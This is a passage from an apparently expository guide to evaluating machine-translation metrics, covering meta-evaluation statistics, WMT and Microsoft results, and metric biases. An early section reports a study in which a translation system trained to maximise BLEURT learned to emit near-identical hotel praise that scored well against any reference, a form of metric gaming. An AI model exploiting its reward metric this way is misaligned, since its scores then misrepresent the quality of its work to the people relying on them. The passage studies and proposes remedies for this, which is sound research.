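| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
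| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative. In German, the system had begun to praise a hotel's location and staff regardless of the source text. It produced one such text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386, more than a third of the test set in total. BLEURT-20 scored the text at 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against almost any reference.

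The German training data contained many similar hotel reviews, so the system could easily learn to write them, but this doesn't fully explain why BLEURT-20 scores them so highly. Yan and colleagues suspect biases in BLEURT's training data. Another possible reason is that BLEURT's artificial examples of bad translations were strings of random tokens, so it was trained less on fluent text unrelated to the reference.

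BLEU didn't have this problem, but training on it hardly changed the systems at all. The study didn't test chrF.

### How both results can hold

In the first experiment, BLEURT was used only to choose among translations that an ordinary system had already produced from the source, which would rarely include a hotel review. In the second, each round of training changed the system, so its candidates could move closer to texts that BLEURT overrates. The English–German system reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 training steps.

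Choosing translations by metric score can also lower their quality if the candidates are poor. When Freitag and colleagues repeated their experiment with a smaller translation system, choosing by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger system, the ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. BLEU fell by 10.4 points for the smaller system and 8.9 for the larger one, so neither metric showed which system had improved.

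The two studies used different versions of BLEURT, which may also have affected the results. The version used for choosing was trained on data that included pairs of unrelated sentences, added to help it handle very bad translations. Neither study tested both versions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Proposed remedies

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the collapse in English–German. One was to keep some of the ordinary training, which rewards the system for predicting each word of the human translation:

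total loss = λ × metric loss + (1 − λ) × ordinary loss

The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. BLEU stayed stable, while the scores from the metrics trained on human ratings rose.

The other remedy was to train on two metrics at once, so that one could make up for the other's weaknesses. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT stopped the mass repetition. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised the COMET score by about 14.5% without a large drop in BLEU. But the evidence for both remedies consists of automatic scores, which, as the study acknowledges, can't reveal a weakness that all the metrics share.

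That risk is greater when the metrics are related. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same or closely related language models tended to rise and fall together. A system tuned on one metric therefore needs checking with a different kind of metric, and with human ratings where possible. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) argues for having translators judge the output, partly because developers then can't optimize a system for a specific automatic metric.

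### From the scores to the likely cause

In this table, "high" and "low" are relative to other translations of the same test set, scored with the same metric. The patterns are only a guide, because several causes can produce the same scores.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU low, chrF and BLEURT high | Different word endings, harmless reordering or an unsuitable tokenizer | Check the tokenizer setting, then compare word forms and word order |
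| BLEU and chrF low, BLEURT high | Valid paraphrase, or text that BLEURT overrates | Have someone compare a sample with the source |
| BLEU and chrF high, BLEURT low | Opposite word, negation or wrong name | Read the words that differ from the reference |
| chrF falls more than BLEU | Omission | Compare lengths and look for missing phrases |
| BLEURT rises after tuning while BLEU drops sharply | System optimized for BLEURT | Count repeated outputs and get human ratings |
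| All three high, but readers complain | Wrong number, or an error in the reference | Compare numbers and names with the source |
| All three low | Unrelated text, wrong language or script, or misaligned files | Check the language and whether each candidate has the right reference |

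## Testing a metric against human ratings

Challenge sets show which planted errors a metric can detect, but real translations contain many kinds of error in unknown proportions. Researchers therefore also compare a metric's scores with human ratings of the same real translations, which is called *meta-evaluation*. The result depends on the translation systems, the raters and the statistic as well as the metric, so the same metric can look excellent in one test and useless in another.

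### The procedure

To test a metric, researchers first choose systems and segments. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses 2022 WMT data with 13 to 15 systems per language pair and MQM ratings for about 1,300 to 1,900 segments per system. The choice of systems can greatly change the result. When Freitag and colleagues tested the metrics submitted to WMT in 2020 on English–German, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM was 0.637 for machine output alone. The average fell to 0.123 when human translations were included, because raters scored those clearly above the machine output and many metrics didn't.

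People then rate the translations. Comparing systems is more accurate when people rate every system's translations of the same sentences, and more accurate still when one person rates all the translations of a given sentence. In simulations limited to 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate system scores by using three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by using longer passages from fewer documents.

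Researchers run the metric on the translations that people rated, keeping the references and settings fixed, and compare the two sets of scores. At *system level*, each system has one human score and one metric score, so 14 systems give 14 data points. At *segment level*, each translated segment has its own pair of scores, which gives thousands of points. Finally, the researchers estimate how much the result would change with different segments, systems or raters.

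### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose a test covers four systems of similar quality:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 79 | 31 |
| C | 78 | 29 |
| D | 77 | 30.5 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the points come to a straight line. If h and m are a system's human and metric scores, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all systems, then:

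r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. It depends on how well a metric matches the sizes of the gaps between systems as well as their order. Here the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is 3.31, so r is about 0.08.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human raters. The four systems form six pairs. The metric gets A–C, B–C and B–D right and the other three wrong, so its accuracy is 3 out of 6. *Kendall correlation* also subtracts the share in the wrong order, which gives 0 here. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two statistics rank metrics identically. Both depend only on the order of the systems, not on the sizes of the gaps between them.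 This suits the most common use of a metric, choosing between two systems.

Pearson jumps to 0.99 when we add a poor fifth system, E, with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10, although the metric orders A, B, C and D no better than before. E alone contributes 80% of the numerator. The four new pairs are all easy, so pairwise accuracy also rises, but only to 7 out of 10, and Kendall rises to 0.4.

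### Outliers in real tests

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same problem in WMT's 2019 results. They identified outliers from the human scores alone, since a system that only the metric misjudges is useful evidence and should stay in. For a system with human score s, they calculated:

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They removed any system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. An outlier affects medians much less than it affects the mean and standard deviation, so it is easier to detect with medians. In the example, the median is 78 and the median distance is 1, so E's z is about −26 and A's is 1.3.

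These are some of the Pearson correlations before and after the removal:

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.88 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Chinese–English | 15 → 13 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.84 |
| English–Finnish | 12 → 11 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 |

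The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares the candidate with the source. Removing two outlier systems cut its English–German correlation from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of the original correlation came from those two systems. For Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation, because BLEU had scored that system too high. Removing it hides a real mistake, which is a good reason to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

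The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence suggesting that metrics fail on strong systems. Ma and colleagues had found that, for several language pairs, the correlations fell towards zero or below it as they narrowed the test to the best systems. Mathur and colleagues instead moved a window of four systems through the whole ranking. For German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. Replacing one system can't plausibly change a metric's reliability that much, so Mathur and colleagues attributed much of the pattern to the small number of systems.

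Agreement among several metrics is not independent confirmation. Across 1,362 pairs of systems, each of five metrics shared more than half of its wrong decisions with all four others.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy treats a clear win and a near tie alike. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed *soft pairwise accuracy*, which also rewards a metric for matching the raters' degree of certainty.

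It uses a paired permutation test. For two systems, a program goes through the segments, swaps the systems' scores at random and recalculates the difference between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the scores can't separate the two. The program calculates one p-value from the human ratings and one from the metric, and the metric's credit for the pair is:

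1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. Four invented pairs show how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| p from human ratings | p from metric | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the metric's scores and the human ratings point in opposite directions, but only slightly, so almost full credit seems fair. Outliers have limited influence because a p-value always lies between 0 and 1.

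WMT adopted this statistic for its system-level test in 2024. It had used Spearman's rank correlation until 2013, Pearson's correlation from 2014 to 2020, and pairwise accuracy from 2021, so a figure of 0.9 means different things in different years.

### Comparing single segments

When segment-level correlation is computed over all translations pooled together, a metric can do well by giving lower scores to translations of hard source texts, even if it doesn't reliably rank good translations of the same text above bad ones. Comparing only translations of the same source avoids this.

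The other difficulty is ties. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of such translation pairs had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly separates all six tied pairs. The versions of Kendall's tau that WMT used from 2010 to 2020 ignored pairs with tied human scores, so the second metric would get 1 and the first only 0.78.

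Their alternative is a *segment accuracy* that counts ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs correctly tied) / all pairs

The first metric now gets 14/15 and the second 9/15. But neural metrics such as BLEURT almost never give two different translations the same score, so they would get almost every tie wrong. *Tie calibration* solves this by treating any two scores no more than ε apart as equal, and choosing the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy. For the second metric, an ε of 1 turns three wrong pairs into correct ties and two right pairs into false ties, which raises its accuracy to 10/15. The best ε for one test set may not suit another, so it can't serve as a general threshold for score differences.

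Segment accuracies need a baseline. On the English–German data, a program that called every pair a tie would score 53.4%, and BLEURT-20 scored 56.8%.

Accuracy also gives a trivial difference the same weight as a disastrous one. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, therefore propose *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP). For every two translations of the same source, it takes the difference in human scores, Δh, and the difference in metric scores, Δm. It then calculates one Pearson correlation over the differences from all segments. Each pair enters in both directions, so the averages are zero and the formula simplifies to:

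PDP = Σ(Δh × Δm) / √(ΣΔh² × ΣΔm²)

Suppose the human ratings for three pairs differ by 1, 1 and 10. A metric whose scores differ by 1, 1 and −1 ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but its PDP is −0.46 because it misranks the pair with the large difference. A metric whose scores differ by −1, −1 and 10 ranks only one pair correctly but has a PDP of 0.96.

DiIanni and Deutsch compared these statistics on WMT's 2024 English–German data. Three of the metrics they tested were controls that shouldn't do well, because each used only one of the candidate, source and reference texts.

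| Metric | Pearson, all translations pooled | Pearson, averaged over segments | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| chrF | 0.142 | 0.220 | 0.431 | 0.192 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.332 | 0.372 | 0.486 | 0.281 |
| Candidate only | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| Source only | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Reference only | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

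The source-only and reference-only programs give every translation of a text the same score, so they are useless for choosing between translations, yet their pooled correlations are higher than BLEU's or chrF's. On accuracy, BLEU and chrF barely improve on these two programs, which always predict ties, and the candidate-only program beats BLEURT-20 without using the source or the reference. PDP puts all three programs below BLEURT-20, but BLEU and chrF still score lower than the candidate-only program. A single extreme score can distort PDP, as it can any Pearson correlation.

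### Noisy ratings and too few systems

Even a perfect metric would fail some of these comparisons, because the human scores are only estimates. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) simulated repeated evaluations by resampling the data for 1,324 pairs of systems from four years of WMT translation into English. A metric that always ranked the truly better system higher would still have disagreed with the human ratings on about 5% of pairs. chrF disagreed on 12.4% and BLEU on 14.1%. BLEURT disagreed on 12.8%, but they tested it only on the 2019 data.

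Most of the metrics' errors were consistent, so a longer test set would not have removed them. The human ratings in this analysis had no consistent error but a lot of random variation. A metric can therefore be the better guide when there are few human ratings or the systems are very close in quality.

A test with few systems is unreliable even when the human ratings are good. With only four systems and normally distributed scores, a metric unrelated to quality is equally likely to get any Pearson correlation from −1 to 1. It has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 0.8 or more, and a 1 in 24 chance of ranking all four systems correctly. With 25 such metrics, all independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one ranks all four correctly.

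Testing more systems helps, but pairwise accuracy remains coarse. The 14 English–German systems in the 2022 test form 91 pairs, but the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different accuracies, and five metrics shared one value. Under soft pairwise accuracy, each metric had a different value, and 163 of the differences between metrics were significant, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy.

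### Crowd ratings and expert ratings

Wei and Jia assume that human ratings are right on average. If the raters share a bias, collecting more ratings only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The 2020 WMT ratings and the professional MQM ratings, which ranked the same systems very differently, also gave different results for the metrics. These are the average system-level Kendall correlations that Freitag and colleagues report:

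| Language pair | With WMT ratings | With expert MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| Chinese–English | 0.309 | 0.443 |

Most of the metrics agreed with the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's own human ratings did. A developer who had only the WMT ratings would have underestimated the metrics and might have chosen the wrong metric.

The MQM and WMT results could differ for reasons other than expertise, since the MQM study had three ratings per segment, WMT averaged fewer than one, and the protocols differed. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. This is a fairer comparison, although the professionals again gave three ratings per segment and the crowd one. For Chinese–English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten, while the crowd ranked them second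 and seventh. The crowd's average scores all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so the crowd hardly distinguished the systems.

Other evidence suggests that crowd workers overlook subtle errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine output higher than professional translators did. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgements at WMT in 2019, and only about half of those came from workers who had passed quality control. The correlations in *Tangled up in BLEU* are based on that year's filtered ratings. They show clearly how outliers distort a correlation but are less reliable as estimates of how well BLEU or chrF would agree with experts.

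### Adding up counts or averaging scores

A test can also mislead if it calculates BLEU or chrF differently from the way people normally do. The standard method sums the n-gram counts across sentences, which gives long sentences more weight than averaging the sentence scores does. If a candidate matches 9 of 10 words in one sentence and 20 of 40 in another, the summed counts give 29/50, or 58%, while the average of the sentence scores is 70%.

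Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, compared the two methods on WMT's 2023 data. They also tried a third, which draws 1,000 random samples of segments, calculates the standard score for each sample and averages the results. These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Metric and method | MQM, three language pairs | Direct assessment, eight language pairs |
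|---|---|---|
| BLEU, summed counts | 0.425 | −0.006 |
| BLEU, average over random samples | 0.762 | 0.456 |
| BLEU, average of segment scores | 0.776 | 0.729 |
| chrF, summed counts | 0.392 | 0.285 |
| chrF, average over random samples | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| chrF, average of segment scores | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.872 | 0.917 |

Cavalin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using summed counts. If their figures are right, summing the counts causes much of the gap between overlap metrics and neural ones.

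But the summed scores look odd. The random-sample method also sums the counts within each sample, so its average should nearly match the ordinary score for the full test set. Yet the two BLEU scores correlated at only 0.53 across 492 sets of system output, and they came no closer together when the test set grew from one segment to 100. A scoring error, such as a program reading only part of each test set, could produce this pattern. Mathur and colleagues used standard BLEU and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 for the language pairs with outliers, before removing the outliers.

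The random-sample rows are therefore a safer basis for comparison. Compared with them, averaging segment scores gains 0.014 for BLEU and 0.002 for chrF with MQM, and 0.273 for BLEU and 0.009 for chrF with direct assessment. Averaging may well help, especially for BLEU, but probably by much less than the headline figures.

Papers still need to state how they calculated a metric's overall score. Thompson and colleagues averaged segment scores for BLEU and chrF to keep their calculations simple, and they believe that recent WMT metric tests do the same. A published correlation for BLEU may therefore not apply to the version that most software reports. Of the 345 translation papers that Cavalin and colleagues checked, only ten explicitly said which method they used.

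### Does the test favour adequacy or fluency?

*Adequacy* is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and *fluency* is how natural and grammatical the translation is. A single human score combines the two, and researchers disagree about whether the usual balance between them is a flaw.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, divided the MQM errors in five WMT data sets from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so no metric could agree with both rankings. The total MQM score ranked pairs the same way as adequacy 96% of the time on average, and the same way as fluency 76% of the time. A metric that detects wrong meanings therefore has an advantage over one that detects clumsy wording when both are tested against the total score.

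Shayegh and colleagues gave two possible reasons for this. Annotators may penalise adequacy errors more heavily, which they accepted as expert judgement. The systems in the test may also happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. If all the systems write equally well, fluency can't affect their ranking, however much readers care about it. Shayegh and colleagues saw this second effect as a bias that a test may need to control, and proposed adding artificial systems with a chosen spread of adequacy and fluency. When they added systems that varied mainly in fluency, the total score's agreement with adequacy fell to 80%, while its agreement with fluency was 73%.

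The same lead author has since abandoned the idea of removing a bias. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that a pool in which adequacy varies more is only biased if it differs from the full range of real translation systems, and nobody knows what that range looks like. They also found the artificial systems unrepresentative. They keep the real systems but give them different weights, and describe the balance with one number:

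β = variance of adequacy scores / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores)

The variances in the 2025 study imply values of β from about 0.69 to 0.88, so the balance varies between language pairs and years, though nobody chose it. With the new method, a researcher chooses β, and an algorithm finds the most nearly equal system weights that produce it. Each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of the two systems' weights. The method can't produce every value of β, because the possible values depend on how the available systems differ.

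Choosing β openly seems better than letting the participating systems determine it. A publisher of medical instructions might want a high value, while someone comparing systems that rarely get the meaning wrong might want a lower one. Choosing a segment-level statistic involves a similar preference. DiIanni and Deutsch consider the candidate-only program's poor result a point in PDP's favour, partly because they think accuracy errors should matter more than fluency errors. A user who cares mainly about natural wording could reasonably disagree.

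## Agreement with human ratings in well-resourced languages

In large tests from 2021 to 2024 on languages with plenty of data, BLEURT generally agreed with human raters more often than chrF and BLEU did, and chrF usually scored slightly better than BLEU. The ranking changed in 2025, when WMT moved to harder texts and more varied languages. The earlier results are therefore partly out of date, but they still make up most of the direct evidence on BLEURT.

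### Microsoft's ratings of 4,380 systems

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), the largest single test, analysed 2.3 million human judgements that Microsoft had collected on 4,380 translation systems between mid-2018 and early 2021. At the time, WMT's tests of metrics covered about 170 systems a year.

In a typical round, Microsoft translated about 500 sentences with two to four systems. Paid bilingual raters compared each translation with the source and scored it from 0 to 100. Each rater scored the same number of sentences from every system, so a strict rater lowered all the systems' scores alike. The archive covers 101 languages, mostly paired with English.

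The main comparison used 3,344 pairs of systems, all in languages that every metric supported. These are the percentages of pairs that each metric put in the same order as the raters:

| System pairs | Number | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Human difference significant (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Human difference very clear (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 94.6 |
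| Significant but not very clear | 541 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 74.3 |

The first row includes many pairs of nearly equal systems, where the raters' own ranking is partly due to chance. When one system was far better, all four metrics nearly always ranked it higher. The last row is the most useful for a developer because it covers real differences that are not obvious. In that row, chrF and BLEU ranked the wrong system higher about one time in four, and BLEURT about one time in six.

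BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 of the 1,717 significant pairs, and in half of those 203 the gap was at least 1.3 BLEU points. When Kocmi and colleagues counted only the pairs whose metric scores differed significantly, accuracy rose to 92.0% for BLEURT, 85.4% for chrF and 83.4% for BLEU. But this test also discards real differences, because raters had found a significant difference in 27% of the pairs it rejected for BLEU.

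### Differences between directions and scripts

The BLEURT in this study was an early version trained only on English, yet it also did well on translations into other languages. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that it had learned some kind of string matching. The breakdown below uses only the pairs with a significant human difference:

| Translations | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English (922 pairs) | 93.8 | 88.7 | 86.9 |
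| Out of English (768 pairs) | 95.1 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Into languages with non-Latin scripts | 93.1 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Into Chinese, Japanese or Korean (44 pairs) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 79.5 |
| Parliamentary debates (78 pairs) | 89.7 | 57.7 | 61.5 |

chrF beat this BLEURT on non-Latin scripts, as one might expect when the rival had learned only English. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean the lead amounts to just two pairs of systems, 39 correct against 37. None of this says much about BLEURT-20, whose training covered many languages.

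The results on the debates are more surprising, because chrF and BLEU did only slightly better than chance. The sources were transcripts of speech, and Kocmi and colleagues speculate that overlap metrics can't match a translation of halting speech to a fluent reference.

Single language pairs vary much more than these groups do:

| Language pair | System pairs | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
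| English–French | 62 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Hindi–English | 41 | 95.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| English–German | 52 | 80.8 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| English–Turkish | 48 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| English–Polish | 57 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hungarian–English | 42 | 78.6 | 95.2 | 90.5 |

French, German and Polish all have plenty of data, so a lack of data can't explain why BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings for Polish but poorly for French. Much of the variation probably comes from which systems happened to be compared. The pairs also overlap because four systems rated together form six pairs, so a metric that misjudges one system can get several pairs wrong. I would not choose a metric for Hungarian based on this table.

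### How BLEU shaped the systems it was tested on

Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human raters. A model that improved the translations but lowered BLEU would usually have been dropped before anyone rated it. This biased comparisons between Microsoft's own models in BLEU's favour.

To look for this effect, Kocmi and colleagues took 333 rounds in which raters had scored two successive Microsoft models and one outside system. On the 161 significant pairs of Microsoft models, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4% of the time, the best result of the 12 metrics, while chrF reached 98.1% and BLEURT 96.9%. On the 246 significant pairs that included an outside system, the order reversed, with BLEURT at 93.5%, chrF at 91.5% and BLEU at 90.7%.

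This evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the rejected models. Models that have passed a BLEU test may also just be easier to rank with any metric. But a company that checks BLEU against its own past launches should expect BLEU to look more accurate than it is.

### WMT's results from 2019 to 2024

WMT's yearly tests are smaller but public. Kocmi and colleagues combined the published correlations for each year from 2013 to 2020 and found no year in which BLEU correlated better with human ratings than chrF. BLEURT first appears in the 2020 results.

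In 2021 the organisers switched to expert MQM ratings for their main test, which covered three language pairs. They ranked metrics by pairwise accuracy, but three language pairs gave them few pairs of systems to compare, and eight metrics, including chrF but not COMET, tied for first place. The organisers changed the method for 2022 to get a finer comparison, and changed it again in each of the next two years.

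| Year | Languages | Ratings | Overall figure | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All pairs, 225 systems | DA | Average system-level Pearson | – | 0.948 | 0.906 |
| 2020 | All pairs, 168 systems without outliers | DA | Average system-level Pearson | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.740 |
| 2022 | English–German, English–Russian, Chinese–English | MQM | Average rank (lower is better) | 1.91 | 4.70 | 5.31 |
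| 2023 | English–German, Hebrew–English, Chinese–English | MQM | Average of 10 tests | 0.776 | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| 2024 | English–German, English–Spanish, Japanese–Chinese | MQM | Average of 6 tests | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.589 |

The figures are comparable across a row but not down a column, because the languages, systems and statistics changed between 2023 and 2024. Those changes explain BLEURT's lower figures in 2024, not a decline in the metric itself.

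In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) ran 201 tests that differed in language, type of text and statistic. Metrics that were too close to separate in a test shared a rank, so even weak metrics have small average rank numbers. BLEU's average rank was 5.31, which placed it 19th of 20 metrics and last among those that use a reference. chrF finished 16th and BLEURT-20 fourth, behind three newer metrics that used larger models or combined several.

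That year's systems included some whose translations had been chosen for their high BLEU, BLEURT or COMET scores. BLEURT overrates text selected by BLEURT, which could easily have weakened its agreement with the raters, but it kept its lead. In the human ratings, translations chosen by BLEURT had a lower MQM penalty than those chosen by BLEU for Chinese–English (2.51 against 3.00) but a higher one for English–German (1.11 against 0.96).

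In 2023 the organisers cut the 201 tests to ten. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, rescaled the correlations from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, then averaged them with the accuracies. On this scale a metric with no information about the translation scores about 0.5. The organisers included one that produced random scores around a number derived from the system's name, and it got 0.529. In 2024 a program that was given only the source text got 0.513. BLEU scored 0.589 that year, only 0.076 higher than that program, while BLEURT scored 0.686, which was 0.173 higher.

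### Why chrF and BLEU come out so close

BLEU and chrF both penalize good paraphrases and miss small errors that change the meaning. Matching characters, as chrF does, helps mainly with word endings, so the two metrics differ from human raters in many of the same ways.

The weighted average also hides differences between tests. In 2023 BLEU averaged 0.002 higher than chrF, a difference that Freitag and colleagues found far from significant. One of the ten tests, the ranking of system pairs pooled from all three language pairs, counted three times as much as each of the others. BLEU ranked 81.5% of the 237 system pairs correctly and chrF 79.5%, a difference of about five pairs. Without that test, chrF would have been ahead, 0.661 to 0.657.

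chrF's advantage over BLEU also depends on the languages tested. English, Spanish and Chinese nouns don't change for case, so two good translations rarely differ only in a case ending. chrF had more room to improve on BLEU in a broader WMT test in 2022, which included languages whose nouns do change for case. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100 on a scale with seven labelled points. Freitag and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.895 for chrF and 0.752 for BLEU on English–Ukrainian, and 0.813 and 0.649 on English–Russian. But chrF barely led for Czech (0.689 against 0.666) and Croatian (0.920 against 0.919), which also have many case endings, so word structure explains only part of chrF's advantage.

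### Results for each language pair

The overall figures combine the ranking of systems with the much harder ranking of single segments. These are the system-level results for the expert-rated language pairs, as Pearson correlations for 2022 and 2023 and as soft pairwise accuracy for 2024:

| Year and language pair | BLEURT-20 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 0.719 | 0.346 | 0.179 |
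| 2022 English–Russian | 0.959 | 0.815 | 0.724 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.594 |
| 2023 English–German | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.917 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 0.937 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 0.880 | 0.809 | 0.734 |
| 2024 English–German | 0.881 | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 0.695 | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 0.887 | 0.767 | 0.740 |

BLEURT-20 leads in all nine rows, and chrF beats BLEU in eight. The sizes of the gaps are much less stable than this ranking. BLEU's correlation for English–German rose from 0.179 in 2022 to 0.917 in 2023, although the metric had not changed. All but one of the 2022 systems were close in quality, with MQM penalties between 0.79 and 1.76. The 2023 penalties ranged from 3.72 to 14.23, and this wider spread makes a high correlation much easier to get.

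BLEURT-20 and COMET-22 had nearly equal overall scores in 2024, but their results differed by language pair. Freitag and colleagues report that COMET-22 was better for English–Spanish, at 0.778 against 0.695, and BLEURT-20 for Japanese–Chinese, at 0.887 against 0.813. Someone scoring Spanish translations therefore had a reason to prefer COMET-22 despite the similar averages.

BLEU and chrF barely tracked human ratings of single segments in several of these tests. For Chinese–English in 2023, the Pearson correlation with the MQM ratings was 0.378 for BLEURT-20, 0.119 for BLEU and 0.063 for chrF. In the comparison of segment-level statistics for English–German in 2024, chrF and BLEU only slightly outperformed the program that was given only the source text.

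The English–Spanish test that year did not distinguish between the metrics. The best translation system had an average penalty of only 0.12 points per segment, so a large share of the translations had no marked errors and tied with one another. BLEURT-20 ordered 68.1% of the translation pairs correctly, counting ties, while chrF, BLEU and the source-only program each scored 68.0%. This test made up a sixth of each metric's overall result, which narrowed the differences between their averages.

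### Tests with more languages

WMT also compared the metrics with human ratings from its main translation task, which covers more languages than the expert ratings. In 2022, over 564 pairs of systems in 13 language pairs, BLEURT-20 agreed with the human ratings on which system was better 83.0% of the time, chrF 76.2% and BLEU 70.7%. In 2023, over 793 pairs of systems in eight language pairs, BLEURT-20 agreed 88.0% of the time, chrF 77.7% and BLEU 77.0%. The metrics rank in the same order as in the MQM results, except that BLEU was slightly ahead of chrF in the 2023 MQM results.

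Some of BLEU's poor results in 2022 may have come from using the wrong tokenizer. For English–Japanese, its correlation with human ratings was 0.282, compared with 0.931 for chrF and 0.907 for BLEURT-20. Freitag and colleagues list BLEU's tokenizer as 13a, which can't split Japanese into words. If they used it for Japanese, that explains most of the gap. Their 2024 report lists separate tokenizers for Chinese and Japanese.

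BLEU's tokenizer alone can't explain its low correlation with human ratings for English–Chinese (0.065), because chrF, which needs no tokenizer, reached only 0.210. BLEURT-20 reached 0.665.

For 2024, Freitag and colleagues used ESA ratings for nine language pairs, on which BLEURT-20 averaged 0.701 and chrF 0.662. BLEURT-20 was level with COMET-22 and slightly behind the best metric, which averaged 0.708. For English–Japanese, however, chrF ranked the systems better, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.865 against 0.824. BLEURT-20 had no Japanese ratings in its training data, but it had no Hindi ratings either, and it still beat chrF in Hindi by 0.906 to 0.852.

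### When the raters or the reference are at fault

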